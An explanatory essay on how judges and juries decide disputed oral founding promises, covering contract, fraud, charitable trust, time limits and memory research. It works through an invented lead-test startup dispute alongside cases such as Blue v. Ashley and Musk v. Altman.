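# How courts judge testimony about private founding intentions and informal promises, and what this means for AI safety pledges

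## What a fact-finder must decide when a founding promise is disputed

People who start an organization together agree in conversation on what it is for, who will own it and what it will never do, and they write down only part of this. If one of them later brings a claim that another broke a promise, a fact-finder who was not there must work out what the founders said and what they meant. The fact-finder may be a judge, a jury or an arbitrator, depending on the case. AI safety pledges, which are assurances that a company will do something or refrain from something for the sake of safety, raise the same task when someone tries to enforce one that was made in a speech or an email and not in a signed contract.

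An invented case is enough to set out the problem. Hanna and Joel start a company in 2016 to build a cheap test for lead in drinking water. Eight years later the test works, a large supplier has paid for exclusive rights to it, and Hanna sues. Her account is that Joel promised her over dinner, before she put in $200,000 of her savings, that the design would always stay open for anyone to copy. Joel denies it. Nobody else was at the table. Three emails survive:

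- Joel to Hanna, the morning after the dinner: "Great evening. Completely with you on keeping it open."
- Hanna to Joel, two months later: "Money's gone across. Glad we see this the same way."
- Joel to a possible investor in 2019, with Hanna copied in: "The design is open for now. Licensing is a conversation for when it works."

Either side's lawyer could build a speech on these. "Did Joel break his promise?" sounds like one question, but it contains four:

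- What did Joel say at dinner?
- What would a reasonable listener in Hanna's place have understood by it?
- What did Joel privately intend when he said it?
- What did Hanna rely on, and what did she know, and when?

The fact-finder must decide what Joel said on one evening. The morning-after email makes it likely that he and Hanna talked about openness and that Joel agreed with something, but it is no evidence that he said "always", which Hanna needs to prove.

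Contract law is usually concerned with what a reasonable listener would have understood. A spoken promise can be enough. Under *Contracts* (2024), a Massachusetts model jury instruction, a person can make an offer by spoken words or conduct, and what matters is what the other party was justified in understanding from it. Under the California instruction reproduced by Justia, jurors decide whether a reasonable person would conclude from each side's words and conduct that there was an agreement, and they "may not consider the parties' hidden intentions." So if Joel said "always" while privately thinking "for a few years", that thought does not help him here.

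A fraud claim depends on what the speaker privately intended. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1902. False Promise* (2025), the state's standard instruction on the subject, requires proof that the speaker did not intend to perform the promise when he made it. If Joel meant his promise in 2016 and changed his mind in 2019, he may have broken it, but it was not a false promise. The 2019 email is weak evidence of what he intended in 2016.

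Hanna has to show that she acted on the promise, and her email about the money helps with that. But she also received the 2019 email. If she read "open for now" and did nothing for five years, Joel's lawyer will argue that she already knew enough to start asking questions. Lawyers call this inquiry notice, and it can start the time limit for suing.

Almost any combination of answers to the four questions is possible. Joel might have said "always" and meant it. Or he might have said "I'd love to keep it open", and Hanna might have heard a commitment that no neutral listener would have heard. Joel's sale of the rights does not establish that he planned to sell them all along, and such a plan would not establish that he lied at dinner, though both inferences are easy to make.

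### Who decides, and how sure they have to be

In an American jury trial, the judge rules on the law and on which evidence the jurors may hear. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Preliminary Instructions*, the jurors find the facts "from all the evidence in the case" and apply the law as the judge gives it to them. The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court whose region includes California. A committee of judges writes its model instructions, and trial judges may depart from them (*Manual of Model Civil Jury Instructions*, 2025). In an English commercial case, one judge normally decides both the law and the facts. An arbitrator also decides both. Arbitrators are private decision-makers whom the parties appoint, often because a contract between them requires it.

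A judge can also use an advisory jury, whose verdict the judge may adopt or reject. This happened in *Musk v. Altman*, the main real example of a founding dispute. Elon Musk sued Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, with whom he had founded the AI company OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, claiming that they had abandoned its founding mission for profit. In May 2026, after a three-week trial described in OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict as the court's own, so neither she nor the jury ruled on whether the founders had broken their word.

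A judge can also end a case before trial, but only if the two sides have no genuine dispute about a fact that matters. Founding disputes tend to get past this stage. In her ruling four months before the trial, Gonzalez Rogers followed California authority that, except in rare cases, whether someone reasonably relied on a statement is a question of fact (FindLaw, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Under that approach, Hanna would probably get her trial.

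Hanna would also carry the burden of proof, because the claim is hers. The ordinary civil standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. In the Ninth Circuit's wording, jurors must find the claim "more probably true than not true." They weigh each piece of evidence regardless of which side produced it, so Joel's own email can prove Hanna's case. Some issues require the higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, which must leave jurors with a firm belief that the claim is highly probable.

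If jurors cannot decide which way the evidence tips, they must conclude that the party with the burden of proof has not proved the point, according to jury instructions from a federal trial court in Northern California, hosted on Justia. When the evidence is one person's word against another's, that rule can settle the whole case. Joel does not have to prove that no promise was made at the dinner. He has to prove something only if he raises an affirmative defense, which is a reason he should win even if Hanna's story is true. A common one is that she sued too late.

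Under this standard, a juror can find each element of a claim more likely than not even when the claim as a whole is probably false. Hanna must prove all seven elements of fraud in the California instruction. Suppose a juror puts the chance at 60 percent for each of three contested ones: that Joel made the promise, that he did not mean it, and that Hanna reasonably relied on it. Each meets the standard, but if the three were independent, the chance that all of them are true would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent. The Ninth Circuit's model wording contains no guidance on this. In practice the elements are related to some extent (if Joel really did say "always", Hanna's reliance looks more reasonable), which reduces the problem but does not remove it. A fact-finder who is only mildly persuaded on several points has good reason to consider how probable the complete story is.

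### How the evidence reaches them

Fact-finders work from sworn testimony, exhibits the judge has admitted, and facts that the lawyers have agreed on or the judge has told them to accept. The lawyers' speeches do not count as evidence. Fact-finders do not look for evidence themselves, and the Ninth Circuit's model jury instructions forbid jurors to do their own research.

Most of the exhibits come from a stage before trial, called discovery in the United States and disclosure in England, when each side must hand over relevant documents. These can include papers the writer never expected anyone else to read, such as the personal notes by Brockman that surfaced in *Musk v. Altman*, according to the order on FindLaw. American lawyers also take depositions, questioning witnesses under oath months before trial. If a witness's account later changes, the other side can read the earlier testimony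 back to them.

In American trials, witnesses usually tell their story live, answering questions from the lawyer who called them. In English commercial courts, a witness's main evidence is a written statement, which has usually gone through several drafts with lawyers, and the live testimony is mostly cross-examination by the other side. In *Judging Truth from Memory*, a lecture on what the science of memory means for commercial cases, Lord Justice Popplewell cited a survey in which a majority of practitioners in the English business courts thought these statements failed to reflect the witness's own evidence. He would still keep the statements because he thinks they serve several useful purposes, but he is concerned that a witness's recollection may change during drafting without the witness noticing.

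American judges also tell jurors that evidence can be direct, such as Hanna's testimony about what she heard, or circumstantial, meaning that jurors could infer some other fact from it. The law gives neither kind more weight. This matters most for Joel's private intention, because all the evidence of it is circumstantial except his own account, and he has a company to protect.

### Honest and wrong

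Hanna or Joel could be wrong without lying, because a witness's honesty is separate from their reliability. Honesty is whether a witness believes what he or she is saying, and reliability is whether it is accurate. Lawyers use the word "credibility" for whether to believe testimony, which covers both. The Ninth Circuit's list of factors for judging credibility mixes the two, including the witness's memory and chance to observe as well as bias, manner while testifying and interest in the outcome. The instruction adds that people often forget or misremember things, and that jurors should not decide that testimony is untrue merely because it differs from other testimony.

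Popplewell thinks, from his own experience, that few witnesses lie in commercial litigation and that most unsound evidence comes from people who sincerely remember something that did not happen. The senior English judge Lord Bingham had said much the same. These are impressions rather than measurements, and neither man could have counted the lies that fooled him. But both spent years hearing witnesses, and there is a plausible mechanism behind their view.

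Memory can go wrong at more than one stage, starting with how people interpret what they hear. Popplewell explains that people who go into a meeting wanting agreement are more likely to interpret what they hear as agreement. People in business also tend to remember expressing themselves more clearly than they did, if vagueness would reflect badly on them. Hanna, who badly wanted the design to stay open, could have heard a promise when Joel said something warm and vague. Joel, who thinks of himself as careful with commitments, could remember a hedge that he never spoke. Both could testify sincerely and still be wrong.

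A fact-finder can therefore prefer Hanna's account of the dinner without finding that Joel is a liar, and for a contract claim that may be enough. But the fraud claim needs a finding about what was in Joel's mind in 2016, and Popplewell thinks memory is especially fallible when witnesses have to recall what they once knew, believed or intended. He says that courts still accept one or more accurate recollections for every honest mistake they reject, and he does not conclude that they should disregard memory.

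### Why founding disputes are harder than most

Popplewell also points out that parties often settle when the written record is clear, so the disputes that reach a courtroom are disproportionately those in which the documents do not cover the critical points or are inconclusive about them. Founding disputes are harder still because they surface late, and much of what matters was spoken between people who trusted one another and saw no need to write it down. OpenAI's founders, for example, set it up in December 2015, and Musk sued in August 2024.

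The stakes have also grown since Hanna's dinner. There was no product then, so nobody was thinking about exclusive rights to one, and Joel gave up nothing by talking about keeping the design open. Now his remark may be worth millions to one side or the other, which gives both of them a motive, conscious or not, to remember it in a particular way. They also no longer like each other. Hanna remembers the dinner as the night a man who would later sell her out made her a promise, while Joel remembers a partner who was always going to be difficult about money. Neither saw it that way at the time, but the fact-finder hears from them only now.

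The same order of work suits Hanna's case, *Musk v. Altman* and an AI company's safety pledge. The fact-finder starts with the legal claim, because it determines which of the four questions need answering. The fact-finder then considers what each witness could have remembered, and only after that whether anyone is lying, since if Popplewell is right, a false account is more likely to be an honest mistake than a lie. Emails, notes and diaries come next. They also need careful reading, because someone who misheard a conversation at dinner will repeat the mistake in a note the next morning. Private intention comes last, because the only direct evidence of it is the speaker's own word and the fact-finder has to infer it from everything else.

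## Choosing the legal claim, and when private intention counts

Hanna's lawyer could bring at least five claims over the dinner. They differ in what Hanna would have to prove and who may sue. Only promissory fraud always depends on what Joel privately intended. The table follows California law and adds the English requirement that the parties to a contract intend it to bind them.

| Claim | What the claimant must prove | Who may sue | Must the claimant prove a private intention? |
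|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | An agreement; an outward intention to be bound; something given in return; terms definite enough to enforce; breach and loss | A party to the agreement | No. What a reasonable listener would have understood is what counts |
| Promissory estoppel | A clear promise; reliance that was reasonable and foreseeable; harm from relying | The person who received the promise and relied on it | No |
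| Promissory fraud | A promise the speaker did not mean to keep; an intent to make the listener rely on it; justifiable reliance; harm | The person who relied on the promise | Yes, the speaker's, at the moment of promising |
| Charitable trust | A donor's expressed intention to create a trust; property; a charitable purpose; use of the property against that purpose | The state attorney general, a trustee, anyone with a special interest and, on the modern view, the donor | Not the recipient's. The donor's intention matters as far as the donor expressed it |
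| Unjust enrichment | A benefit that the defendant received at the claimant's expense; a reason why keeping it is unjust | The person who provided the benefit | Not usually, unless the reason is fraud |

### Contract and the objective test

In *Blue v. Ashley*, an English High Court judgment about a remark in a pub, Leggatt (2017) gave four requirements for a contract, spoken or written. The parties must have reached an agreement and intended it to be legally binding, its terms must be certain and complete enough for a court to enforce, and the person who receives the promise must give or do something in return, which lawyers call consideration. Leggatt knew of no claim on an agreement this century that had failed for lack of consideration, so arguments about informal promises tend to be about the other three requirements.

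Judges apply the reasonable-listener standard, known as the objective test, to all of this, and assume the listener knew the background that both sides knew. In the 1890s the Carbolic Smoke Ball Company advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its product as directed. When a customer caught influenza and claimed the money, the company argued that nobody could have taken the offer seriously. It lost, partly because its advertising also said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Leggatt contrasted this with a party guest who offers a million pounds to anyone who can speak for a minute without hesitating, where no reasonable guest would expect to collect.

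Even a seriously meant agreement may not be a contract. If two friends agree to meet for a drink and one doesn't turn up, the other can't sue for the cost of getting there. Leggatt also cites a case much closer to a founding dispute. Members of a band who were also friends had agreed to share the publishing income from songs credited to one of them, and the court found no intention to create a legal obligation. A social setting, vague language, anger and joking are also evidence against such an intention. American courts, by contrast, generally treat a serious bargain as binding unless the parties showed that they did not want it to be.

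For spoken agreements, English judges do hear evidence of what people privately understood. Without a recording, the judge cannot know the exact words, tone of voice or facial expressions, and what the people present understood may be a good guide to what a reasonable person would have understood. Judges also hear evidence of what the parties did afterwards. Private belief doesn't settle what was agreed, but it was strong evidence in *Blue v. Ashley*.

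### The £15 million remark

Mike Ashley founded the British retailer Sports Direct and owned more than 60 percent of it. Jeffrey Blue, a former investment banker, became a consultant to the company in November 2012. Sports Direct needed a new corporate broker, a firm that would deal with investors on its behalf, and Blue approached Peter Tracey at Espirito Santo Investment Bank. Tracey suggested that Ashley have a drink with two senior colleagues from its trading side, Simon McEvoy and Russell Clifton. On 24 January 2013 the five of them went to the Horse & Groom, a pub in central London. Ashley had probably drunk four or five pints by the time somebody asked how he should reward Blue if the share price, then about £4, went up.

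All five gave evidence in July 2017, and their accounts differed.

| Witness | What Ashley would pay if the shares reached £8 | Deadline | How the witness took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | £10 million, raised to £15 million | Three years | A serious offer, which he accepted |
| Ashley | Remembered no such discussion | None recalled | Obviously a joke, if it happened |
| Tracey | £8 million | 18 months or two years | Not serious; everyone was laughing |
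| McEvoy | £10 million | None recalled | A joke, though Blue shook Ashley's hand on it |
| Clifton | £5 million, doubled to £10 million | None recalled | Banter, or "pub chat" |

Blue said the sum was set when one of the traders came back from the toilet and told Ashley that, with so much to gain, he ought to pay £20 million, and Ashley split the difference at £15 million.

Leggatt believed Blue about the figure, although no other witness remembered it. Clifton independently recalled telling Ashley to double the sum, and McEvoy, under cross-examination, remembered Ashley splitting the difference. Those steps would have led to £10 million only if Ashley had started from £6,666,666, which is not a round number. The conversation had also mattered far more to Blue than to the bankers, so he had more reason to remember it. But Leggatt did not accept the three-year deadline. Blue had not mentioned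 it in a timeline he prepared in January 2015 or in the letter of claim he handed to Ashley that March, and Leggatt thought he had probably reconstructed it later.

Blue proved that most of the words he needed had been spoken, but he lost. Leggatt gave eight reasons why he was "quite sure" that no reasonable person would have taken them as a serious contractual offer.

Three of them concern the occasion. The conversation took place during an evening of drinking in a pub. The evening was meant to win over the bank's traders, so it was a strange time to settle a consultant's pay in front of strangers. The figures came from traders who did not know what Blue earned, and everybody was laughing.

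Three more concern the supposed bargain. Blue's work was worth about £250,000 a year for a five-day week. Leggatt thought a bonus of £2.5 million would have been a massive incentive, and saw no reason why Ashley, who knew the value of money, would offer six times as much. Nobody in Blue's job could "get" a share price to double. The parties had not discussed what work he would do, how they would measure its effect, or how long the price had to stay above £8.

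The last two reasons are about what people privately believed. All three bankers thought Ashley was joking, including Tracey, who was Blue's friend and the only one not drinking. Leggatt also found that Blue had not thought at the time that he was making a contract. Blue wrote nothing down and, by his own evidence, did not mention the matter to Ashley for eleven months. Tracey realized that Blue was taking it seriously only around the time of a barbecue in August 2013, when the shares had risen to about £6.55 and a payout had begun to seem possible.

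Blue's best evidence was the £1 million Ashley sent him in May 2014, after the shares passed £8 on 25 February. Blue said this was a sign of Ashley's commitment to their deal. Ashley first said it was a reward for help with a share bonus scheme, and then, in the witness box, that it also covered advice on property investments. Leggatt found neither explanation convincing, but he did not accept Blue's either. He thought it more likely that Ashley was advancing money against shares Blue expected to receive as finance director, a job the two men had discussed in March. Blue himself said he had turned down an offer to put the payment in writing. When he resigned that December, he complained about his role in a letter to Ashley but did not mention the £14 million he claimed Ashley owed him.

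Leggatt added that the missing deadline would have defeated the claim even if Ashley had been serious. A court can work out a reasonable time for delivering goods from past dealings and trade custom, but it has no basis for deciding how long Blue should have had to double a share price.

Of the eight reasons, Blue's silence is the weakest to apply to other cases. Blue explained it by saying that he trusted Ashley. Leggatt answered that anyone who thought he had won £15 million from a man during a long night's drinking would at least have checked that the man remembered. That is persuasive about Blue, who had worked at Sports Direct for about two months and did not know Ashley particularly well, but it would be less persuasive about two founders who had been friends for years and never confirmed anything in writing.

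### When a contract has to be in writing

Blue's claim could reach trial because no rule required his contract to be in writing. Under the statute of frauds, however, courts will not enforce certain kinds of contract without a signed writing. The rule dates from 17th-century England and was meant to stop people from inventing oral agreements. California's version covers, among other things, agreements to pay someone for finding a buyer for real estate. A signed "note or memorandum" of the agreement is enough, even without a formal contract.

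*Tenzer v. Superscope, Inc.* (Grodin, 1985), a unanimous California Supreme Court decision, dealt with a promise of this kind between two company directors. Superscope was in technical default on more than $45 million of loans and urgently needed to sell its headquarters for about $16 million. According to Michael Tenzer, who had just joined the board, the company's president, Joseph Tushinsky, begged him to look for a buyer. Tenzer found one, telephoned Tushinsky and asked for a finder's fee of 10 percent. Tushinsky agreed, and neither man suggested writing it down. Tenzer then gave him the buyer's name and the sale went through. When the board voted on whether to allow finders' fees for directors, the outside directors were in favor, but the company's employees and members of the Tushinsky family outvoted them, and Tenzer never got his fee.

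The lower court ruled for Superscope without a trial. On appeal, Grodin agreed that the statute of frauds would ordinarily bar the contract claim. But he held that under a doctrine called estoppel, a court can prevent a defendant from using the statute as a defense where this would cause unconscionable injury or unjust enrichment. Tenzer claimed that Superscope had taken what he gave it and then used the lack of a written agreement to avoid paying, so he was entitled to try to prove it.

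That kind of estoppel only removes a defense, but promissory estoppel lets a claimant enforce a promise when there is no contract, usually because the claimant gave nothing in return. The promise must be clear, the claimant's reliance on it must have been reasonable and foreseeable to the speaker, and that reliance must have caused harm. The court can award less than the full value of the promise if that is enough to avoid injustice. A sincere speaker can be liable because the claimant does not have to prove what the speaker meant.

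Reliance is often hard to prove. Blue said he did a great deal of extra work because of what Ashley said in the pub. But Leggatt found that Blue had started this kind of work before that evening, at other executives' request, and that his firm had billed Sports Direct for it. Those findings would also have defeated a promissory estoppel claim, which Blue could not have brought in England anyway, because English courts allow promissory estoppel only as a defense. Hanna has a stronger case on reliance, since she paid over $200,000 within two months of the dinner, but she would have difficulty showing that Joel's promise was clear.

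### Promissory fraud

Fraud normally requires a false statement of fact, and a promise is about the future. California courts therefore treat every promise as also stating a present fact, that the speaker intends to keep it. As Werdegar (1996) wrote in *Lazar v. Superior Court*, "A promise to do something necessarily implies the intention to perform." A speaker who lacked that intention misstated a fact about his or her own mind. The claimant must also prove the other elements of fraud, which are that the speaker knew the statement was false and wanted the claimant to rely on it, and that the claimant justifiably did so and suffered harm.

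Andrew Lazar was earning $120,000 a year running his family's restaurant equipment company in New York when Rykoff-Sexton, a company in the same trade, spent several months persuading him to move to Los Angeles. By his account, he asked for a written contract and Rykoff refused, saying that "our word is our bond." Its executives told him that his job would be secure if he performed well, and that his pay would rise quickly from $130,000 to $150,000. Lazar alleged that the company was already planning a merger that would eliminate his position, and that it limited annual raises to 2 or 3 percent. At 3 percent, his pay would have taken about five years to reach $150,000. He moved his family in 1990 and lost the job in 1992.

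Werdegar had to assume that all this was true because Rykoff had challenged the claim before anyone heard evidence. The court held that these allegations, if proven, amounted to promissory fraud whether or not Rykoff's assurances were enforceable as a contract. Lazar could therefore sue for fraud over the assurances that Rykoff had refused to put in writing, though he could not collect the same losses twice.

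Grodin had reached a similar result for Tenzer, whose fraud claim survived even though the statute of frauds stood in the way of his contract claim. In an earlier line of cases, California courts had barred such claims, reasoning that anyone with an unenforceable oral contract could get around the statute by calling it fraud. Grodin thought the difficulty of proving fraud made this unlikely. To prove that someone never intended to keep a promise, he wrote, "something more than nonperformance is required." He disapproved California decisions implying that a jury could infer bad faith from the broken promise alone, and wrote that a claimant with no other evidence "will never reach a jury."

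Grodin's examples of the "something more" came from a leading textbook on torts. The speaker may have been insolvent when making the promise, may have repudiated it almost immediately, may never have tried to perform it, or may have kept giving assurances after it was clear that he would not perform. None of these is conclusive. An insolvent founder may sincerely expect to find an investor, and someone who gives false assurances in the third year may have meant the original promise.

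Lazar's allegations were stronger because the merger plan and the limit on raises already existed when Rykoff made its promises. Tenzer similarly alleged that Tushinsky knew, when he agreed to the fee, that inside directors under his control would block it, according to Daily Journal's *The promise is the lie*, a guide for lawyers who bring these claims. The guide advises lawyers to look for facts from the time of the promise.

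A lack of intention to perform is not enough to prove fraud either. On Leggatt's findings, Ashley did not intend to pay Blue £15 million, but this was not fraud because he was joking, he was not trying to get Blue to rely on what he said, and no reasonable person would have relied on it.

Claimants have a financial reason to prefer fraud despite the extra burden, because California allows punitive damages for fraud but not for an ordinary breach of contract. A related claim, constructive fraud, requires no dishonest intention. Its elements, as quoted in Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, are a fiduciary or confidential relationship (one in which the defendant owed a special duty of loyalty), an act or concealment that breached the duty, reliance and damage. Founders often owe such duties to their company and sometimes to each other, so constructive fraud can be easier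 to prove than a lie.

### Earlier talk and a final written agreement

When founders do sign an agreement, the parol evidence rule may stop them from relying on what they said beforehand. The Supreme Court of California (2013) states that parties to an integrated written agreement cannot use outside evidence to alter its terms or add to them. An agreement is integrated if the parties meant the writing as the final expression of one or more terms. Although "parol" is an old word for spoken, the rule also covers earlier emails and drafts.

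Suppose Hanna and Joel had signed an investment agreement on the day she sent the money. It gave the company's board full power to license the design and included a clause making it their entire agreement. If Hanna sued for breach of contract, the judge would not let her use the dinner conversation to add a promise that the design would always stay open, however good her evidence of that promise.

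Fraud is an exception. In *Langley v. Rodriguez* (1898), California's highest court observed that courts had often granted relief from written contracts when one side had used fraudulent oral promises to get the other to sign, however much those promises differed from the document. A 1935 decision narrowed this exception to exclude promises that directly contradicted the writing, but the 2013 court overruled that decision. The exception is justified because the claimant is using the conversation to show how the other side obtained the contract, not to change it. If Hanna brought both claims in one trial, the jury might hear about the dinner and have to disregard it when deciding the contract claim.

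### Gifts for a purpose, and money back

If Hanna had given $200,000 to a nonprofit laboratory to develop an open test, instead of investing in a company, she might have had a claim for breach of charitable trust. Such a trust requires property, a charitable purpose, and an outward sign that the donor intended to create a trust. Gonzalez Rogers relied on the Restatement of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law written by legal scholars. Under its third edition, a gift to a charity for its general purposes does not create a trust, but a gift for a specific purpose, such as medical research, does, even if the charity already pursues that purpose. What the donor said or wrote when making the gift matters a great deal. The recipient's private thoughts do not matter, so an organization that accepted the money sincerely and later changed course is as exposed to a claim as one that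 planned to do so all along.

Who may sue is a harder question for a charitable trust than for a contract. Until 1964, only the state's attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. The state's Supreme Court then extended the right to others with a special interest in the trust, such as trustees. The second edition of the Restatement, from 1959, did not let donors sue merely because they were donors, but the third edition does. Before the third edition came out, a California appeals court allowed a donor that had endowed a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA to sue over the university's alleged failure to fill it with a qualified person. Gonzalez Rogers followed the modern approach of letting donors sue, although OpenAI argued that California had never adopted it.

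Unjust enrichment is the most modest of the five claims. The claimant must show that the defendant received a benefit and unjustly kept it at the claimant's expense, and the usual remedy is to give the benefit back. Hanna could ask for her $200,000 back on this basis, but not for an open design. The benefit must also come from the claimant. Gonzalez Rogers rejected Musk's separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft, OpenAI's main corporate investor, because he had not shown that Microsoft received anything directly from him.

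### Time limits and what the claimant knew

Each of these claims has a time limit. In California it is three years for fraud, and two for an unwritten contract or for unjust enrichment based on an implied contract. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* reports a three-year limit for breach of charitable trust. The time normally starts when the last fact needed for the claim occurs, such as the other side breaking the contract. For fraud and some other claims, California postpones the start until the claimant discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it.

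The phrase "has reason to discover" introduces inquiry notice. The fact-finder must decide what the claimant knew and suspected, and when, and what a reasonable person would have done about it. Because the claimant's knowledge and suspicions are a private state of mind, the defendant will search the claimant's emails and texts for evidence of them. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that the time limit defeated both the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims in *Musk v. Altman*.

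Inquiry notice is awkward for the claimant in a fraud case, who must also say that he or she believed the promise. If Hanna testifies that she doubted Joel from early on, she weakens her claim that she relied on his promise, and the limitations period may be found to have begun years before she sued. If she testifies that she never had doubts, she has to explain why his 2019 email about licensing did not worry her. Evidence that Joel later reassured her can help. Gonzalez Rogers declined to treat a claimant's suspicion as conclusive when there was evidence that the other side had then repeated its commitment.

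### The dinner under two claims

Suppose the fact-finder in Hanna's case has reached these conclusions. Joel said over dinner that if Hanna put in the money, the design would always stay open for anyone to copy. A reasonable listener would have taken this as a serious commitment, and Joel meant it. In 2019 he began to think differently, and wrote that the design was "open for now." He sold the exclusive rights in 2024, and Hanna sued within months. She and Joel never signed an agreement about the design.

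Hanna has a good contract claim. Joel made a serious promise in exchange for her investment, and his sincerity in 2016 is no defense to breaking it. The word "always" supplies the duration, the term missing from Blue's deal. Joel's lawyer might argue that the statute of frauds applies, because it also covers contracts that cannot be performed within a year. Courts read that category narrowly, and Hanna could offer the morning-after email as a signed memorandum, though "completely with you on keeping it open" records little of the terms. The two-year limit does not bar the claim if Joel broke the contract only when he sold the rights.

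Her fraud claim fails on the same findings, because Joel intended to keep the promise when he made it. The claim might also be too late. If the 2019 email gave her reason to ask whether he had ever meant to keep the promise, she had until 2022 to sue.

In another version of the case, two facts are different. Hanna and Joel did sign the investment agreement described earlier, whose clause gives the board full power to license the design. On the night of the dinner, Joel also wrote to his brother: "Told her it stays open forever. She won't invest otherwise. We sell the day it works." Hanna first saw this message in 2024, and the fact-finder decides that the 2019 email was too mild to put her on notice of a lie.

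Joel said the same thing at dinner, but the parol evidence rule now keeps his words out of the contract claim, so Hanna loses it. Her fraud claim succeeds if the fact-finder also decides that she was justified in relying on Joel's word after signing a document that gave the board the opposite power. Joel's lawyer would spend most of the trial disputing that her reliance was justified.

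## Testing what an honest witness can remember

Every outcome in Hanna's case has depended on what Joel said at dinner. The fact-finder will learn that mostly from two people describing an evening eight years earlier.

Psychologists divide remembering into three stages: encoding (taking in an event), storage (keeping it) and retrieval (bringing it back to mind). Errors can arise at any stage, and they usually feel just like real memories. Psychologists also distinguish episodic memory, the memory of particular events, from semantic memory, the general knowledge of how the world works. Honest witnesses often go wrong by mistaking general knowledge for a memory of a particular event.

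### Taking in the conversation

People interpret what they hear as they hear it. Popplewell illustrates this with an experiment, published in 1932, in which the psychologist Frederick Bartlett asked people to read a Native American folk tale about ghosts and then retell it. They left out the unfamiliar parts or turned them into something they knew. In another experiment, chess masters who looked at a board for five seconds could place about 16 pieces from memory, while novices could place four. When the pieces were arranged in positions that made no sense as a game, the masters did no better than anyone else.

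Expertise can therefore make one honest witness better than another. If Joel had licensed technology before and Hanna had not, he would be more likely to notice a qualification such as "for now", which she might not have taken in at all.

Honest witnesses can also miss things they aren't paying attention to. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people watched a film of students passing basketballs and counted the passes. About half failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the players and stopped to beat its chest. Popplewell thinks judges are too ready to treat a witness as a liar for missing something obvious. If a recording showed Joel mentioning licensing over dessert, Hanna's denial could still be honest.

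Other people also influence what a witness takes in. Popplewell says that someone's account of a meeting may depend heavily on what a boss or respected colleague said about it, at the time or in a later note. Joel's email the next morning may have helped shape Hanna's idea of the conversation while she was still making up her mind about it. Careful questioning later cannot undo a misunderstanding that was there from the start, so the fact-finder needs to know what each of them wanted from the evening.

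### What people keep

To measure memory for conversation, researchers record people talking and later ask them to write down everything they can remember. They break both versions into "idea units", the smallest pieces with their own meaning, and count the matches. Two psychologists, Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin (2018), reviewed these experiments for a legal audience and reported that people recall between 0 and 20 percent of the ideas after delays of several minutes to several weeks. In one experiment, 128 people tried to recall a seven-minute conversation five minutes after it ended. They recalled 10 percent of the ideas on average, with individual scores ranging from 0 to 40 percent.

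Brown-Schmidt, Jaeger and colleagues (2024), in *Remembering conversation in group settings*, tested 20 groups of three young adults. Two members of each group talked for five minutes while the third sat nearby playing computer chess, and they rotated until everyone had talked to everyone else. They then watched a 20-minute film about astrophysics and took a surprise memory test. On average they recalled 30 percent of what they had said themselves, 23 percent of what someone had said to them and 12 percent of what they had overheard. But about 96 percent of the ideas they reported from their own conversations were accurate, as were 92.5 percent of those they reported from conversations they had overheard.

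Witnesses in a lawsuit are probably less accurate than that. People in these experiments can leave out whatever they are unsure of, and Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin think this is why people report less after a delay but don't seem to become less accurate. But a witness is under pressure to fill the gaps. According to Popplewell, witnesses are reluctant to say that they can't remember because they want to help their side or fear seeming inadequate.

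Accuracy was lower in a 1979 experiment that Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin describe. People tried to recall a conversation after three or four days, and only 56 percent of the statements they attributed to the other person were accurate. They often attributed to the other person things they had only read beforehand or inferred. An inference like this could easily lead someone to remember a promise that was never spoken. If Joel says, "I can't imagine closing it off," Hanna may reasonably conclude that the design will stay open, and years later remember him saying that it always would. Her memory may be faithful to what Joel meant, but that is of limited use if the parties dispute what he meant.

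People generally remember the gist of a conversation better than its words, which weakens a claim that depends on the word "always". But Brown-Schmidt and Benjamin report that people can often tell an exact quotation from a paraphrase when they see both, so some of the wording survives, though it is hard to retrieve without a precise cue. People also remember odd or inappropriate remarks better than routine ones. Hanna had more reason to remember her conversation than a student chatting about favorite music, because she was deciding whether to hand over her savings. Leggatt reasoned similarly about Blue and the £15 million.

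If Hanna remembers Joel making a promise and Joel does not, his not remembering is weak evidence that he never made it. In *MEMCONS* (2023), an experiment by Brown-Schmidt and three co-authors, pairs of people talked and then tried to recall the conversation a week later. Only 4.7 percent of the details were recalled by both partners. One member of each pair had written a memo soon after the conversation, and a week later the memo writers recalled more than their partners, but no more accurately.

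### What the years do

People forget fastest at the beginning. The 19th-century German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he retained 44 percent of what he had learned after an hour, 33 percent after a day and 21 percent after a month. He was memorizing nonsense syllables, so the percentages do not carry over to business meetings, as Popplewell warned when he presented them. Only the general pattern, in which forgetting is fast at first and then slows, is a safe guide. The law firm Mills & Reeve's *The fallibility of human memory and the contemporaneous document "top trump"* (2025) applies the percentages to meetings anyway, and concludes that a lawyer's note written an hour afterwards will probably leave out 66 percent of the relevant material.

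*A Ten-Year Follow-Up of a Study of Memory for the Attack* (Hirst, Phelps and colleagues, 2015) provides the best evidence over a period as long as Hanna's. Between September 17 and 21, 2001, the researchers asked people in several American cities how they had learned of the September 11 attacks. They repeated the questions 11, 35 and 119 months after the attacks, and 202 people answered all four surveys. They then compared six details in each later account, such as whether the news came by radio or television, with the same person's first account.

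| Time since the attacks | Details that matched the first account |
|---|---|
| 11 months | 63 percent |
| 35 months | 56 percent |
| 119 months | 59 percent |

The small rise at the end was not statistically significant. Nearly all the loss came in the first year, but people did not feel they had lost anything. After almost ten years, all but one of the 202 still answered at least five of the six questions. Those who rated their confidence remained very sure of their answers, with averages above 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, but by then confidence was almost unrelated to consistency (a correlation of 0.07).

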